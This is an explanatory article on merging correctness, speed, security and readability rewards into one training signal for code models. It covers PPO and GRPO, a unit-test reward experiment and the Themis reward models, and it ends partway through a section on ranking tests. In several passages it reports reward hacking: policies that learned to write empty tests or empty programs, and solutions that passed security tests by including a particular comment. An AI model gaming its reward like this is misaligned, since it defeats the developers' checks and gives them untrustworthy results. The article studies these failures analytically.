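# Combining several quality rewards into one reward model for code, and the risks of optimising the composite

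## What a reward for code is, and why several are merged

A language model that writes code learns in two broad phases. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text and programs. During post-training, developers train it to produce the outputs they want. One of their main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a scorer gives that output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

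The usual reward for code comes from running the program against tests. Besides correct answers, developers want a program to run fast, stay readable for whoever changes it next, and withstand attack. A developer can give each quality its own score, called a component reward, and merge these scores into one number, the composite reward. The model then trains on the composite.

### One training step

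Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that unpacks an uploaded archive into a folder. The model being trained, called the policy because it chooses outputs, writes the function one token at a time. A scorer then runs the function on a few archives with known contents and returns 1 if every file is extracted correctly and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reduces the update that follows to a product of two things: the direction in which to move the parameters to make this output more likely, and a number for how good the output was. A positive number makes the output more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and the size of the number determines the size of the step.

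The raw reward is a noisy multiplier, so most algorithms first subtract an estimate of the policy's average reward for that prompt. The remainder, called the advantage, measures how much better the output did than average. Two algorithms are common in work on code, and they differ mainly in how they estimate that average.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the eventual reward from each point in the output. It also caps the size of each update. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more likely by a set fraction, making it even more likely no longer increases PPO's objective. The same cap applies in reverse to tokens with a negative advantage.

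GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced, does not use the value function. The policy generates several outputs for the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four archive functions passes the tests, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The working function gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each broken one gets about −0.58. Every token in an output receives the same advantage, including the good lines of a function with one bad line. If all four functions pass, all four advantages are zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update, even if one of the functions is badly written or unsafe to run.

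Many training runs add a KL penalty to keep the policy's output probabilities close to those of its starting version. The algorithm then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A larger β keeps the policy closer to a model that already writes sensible code, but leaves less room to increase the reward. The penalty is less common than it used to be. Lambert notes that many runs that train models to reason on problems with checkable answers turn it off entirely, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) lists a code model, DeepCoder, whose developers removed it from GRPO.

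### What passing the tests leaves out

Tests are useful as a reward because they are deterministic, often need little compute, and depend on what the program does rather than what it looks like. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi et al., 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommends building the reward around tests wherever the code can run.

Tests are an imperfect measure even of correctness. A test suite that checks too little passes incorrect programs, and one that is too strict fails correct ones. For instance, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Introducing FrontierCode* that a test may check for an exact error message or function name that the task never specified. Better tests can reduce both kinds of error. The harder problem is code that passes every reasonable test but that a competent programmer would still reject.

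In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR measured how common such code is. Four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' own strictness (they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged). They rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue, so the tests had missed ordinary errors too. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, and METR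 does not claim that the gap reflects a fundamental limit on their ability.

Newer models have not closed the gap. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades models on criteria written by open-source maintainers, and a solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer regards as a hard stop. When the benchmark was released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Cognition made the tasks hard on purpose, so these scores don't estimate how models do on everyday work.

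The gap is widest for security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task describes only what the software should do. One hidden set of tests checks whether the code works, and another attacks the running program. Six frontier agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the highest rate of code that both worked and withstood the attacks was 25.1%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Ordinary code is probably safer, because every task comes from a place where somebody had already made a security mistake and the selection favoured difficult cases. Still, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported a similar pattern. The agent that solved the most tasks, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions for 57% of them, and 79.3% of those solutions were insecure.

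Wu and colleagues mention an importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its directory. If no test contains such an archive, the safe and unsafe versions earn the same reward, so the reward does not steer training towards the safe one.

### Scoring the other qualities

Developers mostly try to reward four qualities in code: correctness, efficiency, security, and readability (usually grouped with maintainability). Tests score correctness, but each of the other three needs its own scorer, and each scorer misses some problems.

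A test harness can measure a program's efficiency by timing it, but only on the inputs the harness contains. *CorrGRPO* (2026) measures efficiency as the share of eligible programs that run strictly faster than a reference solution. This yes-or-no threshold gives the same credit to a program that is 1% faster and to one that is ten times faster. Timing alone would also reward a function that returns immediately without doing its task. For that reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares softer blends of speed and correctness with rewards that credit speed only when the program is correct.

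For readability and maintainability, the scorer that needs the least compute is a static analyser, a program that finds defects or style problems in code without running it. It can catch undefined variables, type mismatches and breaches of a style guide, but it is much less useful for judging design. Lu and colleagues describe a C++ task in which the model had to route every warning message through a new helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a multi-line warning, then wrote the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changes where the helper sends its output, the first line will go to the new destination and the rest will still go to the error stream. In the benchmark, this flaw is grounds for refusing the patch.

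Catching such problems requires reading the code. Lu and colleagues use a language model to review the change against written instructions. The alternative is a reward model, a trained model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a score. To build one, developers collect pairs of programs in which the better one is labelled, then train the model to score that one higher. The model can capture judgements that nobody has managed to write down as a rule, but it also learns any errors in the labels, and Masud and colleagues warn that its calibration can drift. Reward models for code have so far been strongest on correctness, where they are needed least. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, quotes the developers of one such model, who say that existing ones have "limited proficiency" at anything else.

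Code security can be scored with static analysers or with tests that attack the running program. Static analysers such as Bandit, which scans Python, look for patterns that often indicate a vulnerability. They take little effort to run and work on any program, but Wu and colleagues observe that they don't check how the program behaves. Attacks give better evidence but take far more work. The five security experts on the benchmark rewrote the tests for every publicly catalogued vulnerability they selected, because many existing tests inspected the source text, and a solution could sometimes pass them by including a particular comment. Neither kind of scorer is enough on its own, because a program that does nothing passes every security test and gives an analyser nothing to flag.

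All of these scores are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what developers want. Training a policy on a proxy risks overoptimisation, or training past the point where a higher proxy score means better results. It also risks reward hacking, where the policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want, for example by inserting the magic comment.

### Four places to combine the qualities

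Suppose the policy writes an archive function that passes every test but lets an attacker overwrite any file on the machine. Judged on correctness, this output should become more likely, but judged on security, it should become less likely. The parameters can move only one way, and the update multiplies its direction by a single number, so the qualities have to be combined somewhere between the judgement of the code and the finished model. Masud and colleagues fairly describe them as competing criteria that resist reduction to a single signal, but the algorithm still requires that reduction. Developers can combine the qualities in four places.

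Developers can make the trade-off between qualities in the labels that train a reward model. A judge who compares two archive functions can weigh speed, clarity and safety together and mark one function as better, and the reward model learns to reproduce that verdict as a single score. *Themis* (2026) trains code reward models on several criteria, including readability and maintainability. If the labels record only an overall verdict, the trade-off is stored only in the reward model's parameters, and changing it means relabelling and retraining. There is little evidence yet on how well this works as a training signal for code. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that used such a model as the reward and then measured readability and maintainability with independent instruments.

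Most published work on code combines scores from separate scorers instead. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) adds a test reward and a security reward based on Bandit's findings, each with its own weight. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a grammar check, findings from the static analyser Ruff, a KL term and optional task-specific rewards. Developers can easily see and change the weights. The drawback is that a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another, so an empty file may still receive the security share of the reward. Masud and colleagues advise against sums that let secondary scores offset failed tests. They prefer a gate, a rule that counts one component only if another has reached a set level. However, the fixed weighted sum was the common choice in the papers they surveyed.

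GRPO makes it possible to combine rewards one step later, as advantages instead of raw scores. The algorithm compares the outputs in a group on each quality separately, then merges the results. *CorrGRPO* takes this approach. Its experiments on Python code use seven component rewards, several of which depend on one another: a program has to parse before it can compile, compile before it can run, and run before it can pass its tests. A program with one misplaced bracket therefore misses several rewards. Treating those rewards as independent would count the same mistake repeatedly, so the method normalises for the correlation between them.

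Finally, developers can keep the scores separate and combine the qualities in the policy itself. They can train in stages, with a different reward or different tasks in each; AceReason, for instance, was trained on mathematics first and then on code. They can also train several specialised copies of a model and merge their parameters, as Lambert reports Cohere did for Command A. In a more recent variant, one student model writes its own outputs and learns from several specialist teachers. Nvidia used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra. These recipes divide the work by skill or subject, so using them to combine a specialist in fast code with one in secure code would be new. With this approach, developers don't have to choose weights for a composite reward, but the order of the stages or the proportions of the merge still determine the trade-off between qualities, and a later stage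 can undo what an earlier one taught.

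## An early experiment: one reward model trained on several unit-test quality checks

*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2023, revised December 2024) describes an early attempt to build one reward model from several quality scores. The team trained OpenAI's Codex to write unit tests, short programs that each check one function or method, that follow good practice. Their 12-billion-parameter version of Codex is many generations old, so the scores are out of date. The comparison is still useful because the team trained on the same four checks separately, in sequence and added together, and published results for nearly every combination.

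### Turning checks into a reward

A unit test normally calls the method under test and then makes an assertion, a statement that fails the test unless a condition holds. One example in the paper tests Stop, a method that ends a benchmark run. The test creates a benchmark command, calls Stop, and asserts that the command has stopped.

The team wanted every test to contain an assertion and to call the method under test. They also wanted to avoid two "test smells", patterns that tend to make tests harder to understand and maintain. One is the same assertion twice in a row, and the other is conditional logic or exception handling, such as an if statement or a try/catch block. The team wrote a static analyser, Quality Analyzer, that checked for all of these by parsing the source code.

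The team collected 62,103 C# methods from 82 open-source projects, keeping only methods for which developers had already written tests. Codex then wrote 100 tests for each method. About 83% of the tests had valid syntax, 69% contained an assertion and 63% called the method under test. The smells were rare from the start, each appearing in just over 2% of tests.

Training had three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned Codex on generated tests that had valid syntax and passed all four checks, so that it learned to imitate them.
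2. They trained a reward model on 10,000 generated tests. The model predicted a score for each test, and training reduced the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the prediction and the analyser's score.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned Codex on 1,000 prompts to raise the predicted score, with a KL penalty.

This reward model learned from numbers instead of comparisons between outputs, so the team had to decide what the number should be. When they trained on one check, a test with invalid syntax scored −1, a valid test that failed the check scored 0, and a valid test that passed it scored 1. To combine several checks, they added the points:

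R(x, y) = R₁(x, y) + … + Rₖ(x, y) if the syntax is valid, and −1 otherwise.

Here x is the prompt, y is the test, and each R on the right is the score for one of the k checks. Valid syntax works as a gate, and the k checks count equally.

When all four checks are summed, the test for Stop scores 4. Removing its assertion lowers the score to 3, although the test would then pass whether or not the command had stopped. Wrapping the original test in a try/catch block lowers the score by the same amount, though most developers would surely mind the missing assertion more. With its whole body removed, the test still scores 2, because it has no repeated assertions and no conditional logic.

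The team added the points together before training the reward model, so the model never received the separate scores. A label of 3 does not show which check failed, so the model has to learn this from many examples. Giving assertions more weight would have required relabelling and retraining, but this would have been quick because a program produced the labels and training took about two and a half hours on eight GPUs.

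The team acknowledge that the analyser could have supplied the reward directly. They preferred a learned model because it could later take in human feedback and could estimate a score for code that a parser cannot handle. The experiment used neither advantage, so the reward model could at best reproduce scores that the analyser already computed exactly.

### Adding the checks together

The table below shows the share of generated tests with each property, measured on methods from projects the team kept out of training. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last two. The figures in the top row come from four models, each trained only on the check in its column.

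| Checks in the reward | Contains an assertion | Calls the method | Repeats an assertion | Has conditionals or exception handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check at a time | 92.8% | 90.9% | 1.35% | 0.16% |
| Assertion + call | 93.1% | 88.4% | 1.60% | 0.19% |
| Assertion + no conditionals | 96.8% | 91.5% | 1.22% | 0.06% |
| Call + no conditionals | 96.5% | 90.8% | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Assertion + call + no conditionals | 88.0% | 76.1% | 0.78% | 0.42% |
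| Call + no repeats + no conditionals | 92.9% | 92.8% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| All four | 89.8% | 84.7% | 1.19% | 0.21% |

Training on each of the six possible pairs of the four checks gave 12 results, one for each check in each pair. Six were better than training on that check alone and six were worse. The team reports three of the four possible triples, and four of those nine results were better and five were worse. With all four checks in the reward, 89.8% of tests contained an assertion and 84.7% called the method under test, both lower than for models trained on one check.

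The even split among the pairs closely follows the individual checks. Assertions became more common in all three pairs that rewarded them, and conditionals became rarer in all three pairs that penalised them. The other two checks got worse in all three of their pairs, with fewer calls to the method under test and more repeated assertions. Some of these changes are tiny, such as the fall of a tenth of a percentage point in calls when the team paired them with conditionals.

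Steenhoek and colleagues consider their best model to be the one rewarded for calling the right method and penalised for using conditionals. Compared with the original Codex, the share of its tests that contained assertions was 23.2 percentage points higher, and the share that called the right method was 17.9 points higher. Supervised fine-tuning had already produced about half of the improvement in assertions. The model also beat the mid-2023 version of GPT-4 on syntax and all four checks, though GPT-4 wrote far more comments and descriptive test names.

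Whether this pair is the best depends on what a developer values. The pair that rewards assertions and penalises conditionals did slightly better on assertions and calls but slightly worse on both smells.

### Training on one check after another

The team also trained policies in sequence, first on one check and then with a reward model for another. The reward stays simple at each stage, and the results show how much of what the policy learned in the first stage it kept after the second.

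Four checks give 12 ordered pairs. In six of them, the model did at least as well on the check trained last as a model trained on that check alone, and in the other six it did worse. On the check trained first, it did better in seven cases and worse in five.

Repeated assertions account for three of those five. The original Codex repeated an assertion in 2.77% of tests on the same methods. Training on that check alone lowered the rate to 1.35%, but a further stage on any other check raised it to between 2.40% and 2.78%, undoing most or all of the improvement. The effect of training on the check for the presence of assertions lasted much better. In all three sequences that began with that check, more than 93% of the final tests contained an assertion.

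The training order also mattered. When the team trained on calls first and conditionals second, 93.4% of tests called the method under test and 0.94% repeated an assertion. With the order reversed, 86.0% called the method and 3.06% repeated an assertion.

Later work outside code quality has also found forgetting that depends on the order of training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained chat models on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, one after the other, and measured the reward margin, which is how strongly a model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. The margin for harmlessness fell by 24% when helpfulness training came last, while the margin for helpfulness fell by 69% when harmlessness training came last. In both cases, the model only partly forgot the first objective, as it still favoured the preferred answer more than half the time.

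Studies of training across different tasks differ on how serious the problem is. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning in a second domain usually lowers performance in the first, and that training in one domain can limit what the model learns in the next. However, *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in five environments one after another and got results comparable to training on all five together.

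Separate environments may be easier to handle than separate quality checks, because an agent can tell from the prompt which environment it is in and behave accordingly. Steenhoek and colleagues changed the reward but kept the same kind of prompt, so each new reward acted on the same outputs as the last. Recognisably different prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning domains have them too.

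Some evidence also favours training in stages. *PilotRL* (2025) trained agents first to follow plans and later to make them, and found that applying the rewards from all stages at once gave worse results. The paper attributes this to the rewards conflicting early in training, before the model could follow a plan reliably. But a developer who trains in stages still has to choose an order, and even four checks can be ordered in 24 ways. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a language model trained in a long series of stages, reports that the best order changes with the model's existing behaviour.

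### Why more checks did not give better tests

Steenhoek and colleagues offer several explanations for their mixed results, and their own figures give a partial test of each.

The paper notes that some properties occur together. In its data, 34% of calls to the method under test were inside an assertion, so a reward model trained to favour calls might also learn to favour assertions. This fits the odd result that the model rewarded only for calls wrote more tests with assertions than the model rewarded only for assertions. But if the two properties support each other, rewarding both should work well, and that pair was one of the weaker ones. The reward models also reached almost zero error on validation data, which would be hard if they were confusing calls with assertions. The link more likely came from the policy, which gets both properties at once if it learns to write calls inside assertions.

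The team also suggest that some checks conflict. A model that writes more assertions has more chances to repeat one, and the model rewarded for assertions and penalised for repeats did produce more repeats, at 1.78%. But this conflict does not explain the highest or lowest repeat rates among the pairs. The highest, 1.98%, came from the model trained to avoid repeats and conditionals, which had no reward for assertions. The lowest, 0.55%, came from a model with no penalty for repeats.

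Finally, they suggest that longer sums are harder to optimise. As the range of possible rewards grows, the policy may get stuck in a local optimum, where its outputs score fairly well and it stops finding better ones. The poor result with all four checks fits this explanation, but the triples fit it less well. They all have the same range of rewards, yet one improved every property in its reward, while another made all of its properties worse and cut calls to 76.1%.

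Two features of the set-up could also explain much of the pattern. First, the team tuned the training settings by hand on models trained with one check. If they kept the same KL coefficient for the sums, the KL penalty lost relative weight, because the highest possible reward rose from 1 to 4. The policy would then have had more freedom to move away from sensible tests. Second, the team reports one result for each combination. Averaging over 100 tests per method reduces the effect of chance in generating tests but not in training, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much of a 15-point fall comes from the reward and how much from an unlucky run.

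### Empty tests and the choice of checkpoint

During training, some policies began to produce a narrow range of outputs, such as tests with no code in them, or ignored every quality except the one in the reward. When the team skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained the original Codex directly, the model also wrote repetitive assertions and comments.

The paper does not link each failure to a particular reward, but the empty tests are unsurprising given the scoring rule. If the reward only penalises repeated assertions, or only penalises the two smells, an empty test earns full marks. A reward for assertions or calls favours tests that contain something, which is an argument for combining checks even though the average results were mixed.

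Quality Analyzer could detect empty tests, but the team had left that check out of the reward because only 0.34% of Codex's original tests were empty. A mistake's frequency before training is a reasonable guide to what to improve but a poor guide to which safeguards are needed, because training can quickly make a rare mistake common if it scores well. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes the same problem with ordinary code, where a policy trained only on a quality reward learned to write empty programs or bare comments.

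To avoid the collapsed models, the team compared checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. According to the paper's appendix, they generated tests for a separate set of methods, added up the rates of good practices, subtracted the rates of smells, and kept the checkpoint with the highest total. The main text instead describes stopping according to the reward model's predicted score. The total used in the appendix is a second composite, so even a model trained on a single check was selected partly on the others. The comparison between single and combined rewards therefore doesn't fully isolate the effect of combining them.

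The team's choice of best model also conflicts with the formula. On the published test results, the formula gives 186.7 for the model trained on calls and conditionals together, and 188.7 for the one trained on calls and then conditionals.

Quality Analyzer therefore supplied the scores for training and selection, as well as the final grades. The study has no real held-out measure, meaning a quality measure used in neither the reward nor the selection. The closest is documentation, which the team left out of the combined rewards. The trained models wrote fewer comments and fewer descriptive test names than the original Codex.

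Much of that decline came from supervised fine-tuning, because the examples that passed the other checks seldom had comments or descriptive names. Rewarding each of these properties directly did not bring them back, and the team suspects that the fine-tuned model was a poor starting point. The syntax penalty may also have discouraged comments, because Codex sometimes kept writing a comment until it hit the length limit, which left the test unfinished and led to a reward of −1.

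### Tests that nobody ran

Quality Analyzer only reads source code, so the study has no figures for how many tests compile, how many pass on correct code, or how much of the code they execute (coverage). The team left those measurements to other work.

The omission matters because a set of tests can do reasonably well on these checks while running almost none of the program's code. Siddiq, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Generate JUnit Tests*, ran Java tests written by Codex and two other models. On short, self-contained programming problems, Codex's tests covered more than 80% of the code. On classes from 47 open-source projects, no model's tests covered more than 2%. Steenhoek and colleagues compared their own C# tests with the Codex tests from those projects and found broadly similar rates for two of the checks. Among the C# tests, 27% had no assertion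 and 2.8% repeated one, compared with 21% and 1.4% of the Java tests.

Even a test that runs may check very little. For example, a test that calls the method and asserts only that the result is not null passes all four static checks and may cover much of the method, but it would miss most wrong answers. For this reason, *Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) gives no reward for coverage. It uses mutation testing, which plants small bugs in a program and counts how many the tests catch. Its basic reward is 0.2 times the share of tests that pass on the correct program plus 0.8 times the share of planted bugs caught, and it is zero if the tests fail to run.

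On a benchmark of Python functions, tests from the researchers' smallest model caught 14.5% of planted bugs before training. Training with the basic reward alone raised this to only 18.9%, but it reached 49.9% when the researchers added a bonus for small sets of tests and gave each test separate credit for the bugs it caught. Because of how the rewards were weighted, a smaller share of the tests passed on the correct program (68.8%) than with a rival method that caught far fewer bugs (72.7%).

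Other recent work has also moved towards execution-based rewards, and Masud and colleagues list execution as the main reward for generating tests. But execution takes a lot of computing time. Running the tests and scoring them against planted bugs took about 60% of Huang and colleagues' training time.

A learned reward model could remove the need to run tests if it could predict their results. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained models to do this for Java, Python and Go. Given the source code and a new test, the model predicts whether the tests will compile and run, whether coverage will rise, and whether they will catch more planted bugs. It keeps the three predictions separate. The best average F1 score was 0.69 out of a maximum of 1, where F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Steenhoek and colleagues' reward models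 had almost no error, but they only had to predict what a parser can read directly from the code.

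## Reward models that score several qualities of code

A parser could supply exact scores for the unit-test checks in the previous section, but no program can do the same for maintainability. People find it easier to say which of two versions is better, so most reward models learn from these comparisons. This lets developers train a reward model on readability or security as well as correctness, but the scores have no fixed zero or unit, which makes them difficult to combine.

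### Learning a score from pairs

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score, r, and turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a reward model gives one archive function a score of 2.0 and another a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 0.82. The training loss for the pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. The loss is 0.20 if the judge chose the first function and 1.70 if the judge chose the second. Training lowers the average loss by raising the scores of preferred outputs and lowering those of rejected ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward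 differences.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same 0.82 as scores of 2.0 and 0.5, so a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and the model may use a different zero for every prompt. This makes no difference when a developer compares two outputs for the same prompt, but a gate that requires a security score above zero would be arbitrary. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly point out that taking the minimum or median of several reward models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own zero.

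Mixing criteria causes a different problem. For example, version A of the archive function might be short and clear, while version B has extra code that stops files from landing outside the target folder. A readability judge picks A, and a security judge picks B. If the training data contain both verdicts equally often, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the model learns nothing from either judge. If there are three security verdicts for every readability verdict, the loss is lowest when B scores about 1.1 higher than A, which corresponds to a 75% probability that B is preferred. That margin depends only on how many pairs of each kind someone happened to collect, not on a decision about how much security should matter.

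A reward model can avoid interference between criteria if its input states which criterion applies, because it can then give the same program one score for readability and another for security.

### How Themis learns five criteria

To test this idea, *Themis* assembles more than 350,000 pairs of programs, each labelled for one of five criteria: functional correctness, execution speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion for readability and maintainability. The programs are in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby.

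Just over a third of the pairs come from GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. The team searched for commits that changed a single file and trained classifiers to find those related to each criterion. They kept changes that projects had merged and not reverted, then used several language models to remove any without a single clear purpose. The version after the change counts as better. A language model then wrote a task that either version could plausibly answer. Most of the other pairs come from existing datasets. They include contest solutions that differ in speed, programs with and without a vulnerability, and working programs into which a language model had inserted bugs.

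The team trained six reward models, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, from the open-weight Qwen3 language models. It trained each model first on about 110,000 pairs covering general preferences such as helpfulness, then on the code pairs. In 65% of the training examples, a written instruction described one criterion. The instruction for security, for example, mentions input validation and proper error handling, and tells the model to score safer code higher. Another 20% listed all the criteria, and 15% had no such instruction. After training, a developer can change the instruction to get a different score for the same program.

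The training loss for a pair has three terms:

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂) − λ log p(y₁) + μ(r₁ + r₂)²

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred program, y₁, and r₂ is the score of the rejected one. The function σ is the Bradley–Terry formula above, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. The middle term trains the network to predict the text of the preferred program, as an ordinary language model would, to discourage overfitting to the training pairs. The last term keeps the two scores centred on zero. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, it adds 6.25μ to the loss. Lowering both scores by 1.25 would remove that penalty without changing the predicted probability.

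The formula above corrects a sign error in the paper, where one minus sign precedes all three terms. Minimising the printed version would push the sum of the scores away from zero. Eisenstein and colleagues, who proposed the term, made the same error in their equation, although they wrote that the sum should move towards zero. The Themis code almost certainly had the right sign. The team used a modified copy of the TRL software library, and according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the term minimises the squared sum. The team also found that larger values of μ restricted how much the scores varied, as a penalty would.

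### Earlier reward models beyond correctness

To compare reward models, the team built a benchmark of about 8,900 pairs of programs. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better program higher, so guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of the selected models got right. AceCodeRM and CodeScaler are earlier reward models trained to judge whether code is correct. The next two are general-purpose models.

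| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Themis-RM-0.6B | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
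| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

The paper calls existing reward models largely unusable for qualities such as efficiency and security. That is fair for AceCodeRM-7B, which does little better than guessing on speed and security, but too harsh for Athene-RM-70B, which picks the more secure program 78% of the time. The smallest Themis model still beats every earlier model in the comparison on all four criteria other than correctness, with less than a hundredth of Athene's parameters.

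The paper's overall averages understate the difference because about 54% of the pairs test correctness. Nemotron's average over all pairs is 78.4%, but it drops to 71.1% if each criterion counts equally. Themis-RM-32B's average barely changes, from 91.8% to 91.3%.

Themis has an advantage on its own benchmark because the team collected many of the benchmark pairs with the same method as the training pairs. These benchmark pairs come from later commits in different projects, which prevents direct copying, but the model may still have learned what the method tends to select. On maintainability, Themis-RM-8B gets 88.4% of the team's own commit pairs right, but only 60.9% of 128 Python pairs from an older benchmark, NoFunEval, whose maintainability fixes had passed a static analyser's checks. The larger 32B model does no better on those pairs, at 59.4%. The sample is small and most earlier models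 also do poorly on it, but the gap suggests that 88% accuracy may not carry over to another definition of maintainability. The security results hold up better. The 8B model gets 94.8% right on 173 pairs from outside the commit collection, in which a language model had repaired vulnerable programs.

### How much the criteria interfere

To find out which parts of the recipe matter, the team retrained the 8B model with some of them changed or removed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version got right.

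| Version of the 8B model | All pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about the relevant criterion | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Same model, asked about all criteria | 88.2 | 90.9 | 81.1 | 92.0 | 82.5 | 91.4 |
| Trained without criterion prompts | 87.9 | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 |
| Correctness pairs only | 78.6 | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
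| Speed pairs only | 72.7 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
| Memory pairs only | 67.7 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability and maintainability pairs only | 72.0 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security pairs only | 73.4 | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
| Single-criterion models merged | 77.1 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 62.4 | 78.4 |

Interference is modest. Asking about one criterion at a time gives 89.78% accuracy over all pairs, and listing every criterion gives 88.16%. Training without criterion prompts gives 87.88%. Leaving out the prompts lowers accuracy most on readability and maintainability, by four percentage points, and by only about one point on correctness.

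Training on all five criteria also worked better than training on one. The model trained only on readability and maintainability got 71.1% of the pairs for that criterion right, compared with 86.1% for the full model. Each of the other four single-criterion models also did worse than the full model on its own criterion. The paper concludes that training on one criterion helps with the others. Some of the gain may come from having more data, because each single-criterion model trained on only part of the collection.

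The other parts of the recipe mattered about as much as the prompts. Removing the two extra loss terms gave an accuracy of 87.2%, and also removing the initial training on general preferences gave 85.1%. Mixing programming languages caused little interference. A model trained on 50,000 Python pairs got 86.0% of the benchmark's Python pairs right but only 69.5% of its C# pairs. Spreading the same number of training pairs across all eight languages gave 85.2% on Python and 82.9% on C#.

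The criteria interfere with each other only modestly, probably in part because few pairs force a choice between them. The team kept commits with a single purpose, and its filter gave the highest ratings to changes that introduced no new problems, so conflicts like the one between the short archive function and the safe one are probably rare in the data. When one program is safer and the two are otherwise similar, a general sense of good code is usually enough to choose between them.

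Using a single score for overall quality lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and the model has to read each program once instead of five times. But the benchmark doesn't test whether the score can weigh one quality against another, which is its main job. Each pair is labelled for only one criterion, so no judge has decided whether a safer program is better than a faster one. The training labels also came from one criterion each, even when the instruction listed them all. The resulting score must still favour either the safer program or the faster one, and the paper doesn't measure how it weighs safety against speed.

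Five separate scores let a developer choose the weights or add a gate. But the scores have no common unit, because the loss doesn't make a point of security equal to a point of readability. If security scores range from −6 to 6 and readability scores from −1 to 1, security will dominate a plain sum. One way to limit this imbalance is to pass each score through a log-sigmoid function before adding them.

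### Ranking many programs and resisting tricks

During training, a reward model has to compare many outputs for the same prompt, and some of those outputs may have features that mislead it. The Themis paper tests both situations, but only for correctness.

The ranking test used 40 solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems, which were run to find out which were fully correct. It measured how well each reward model's top ten captured the correct programs. Themis-RM-8B and CodeScaler-8B both scored about 95% in all three languages tested. Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B have almost the same accuracy on the benchmark's correctness pairs, at 87.7% and 87.3%, but in the ranking test Skywork scored about 91% and Athene between 25% and 29%.

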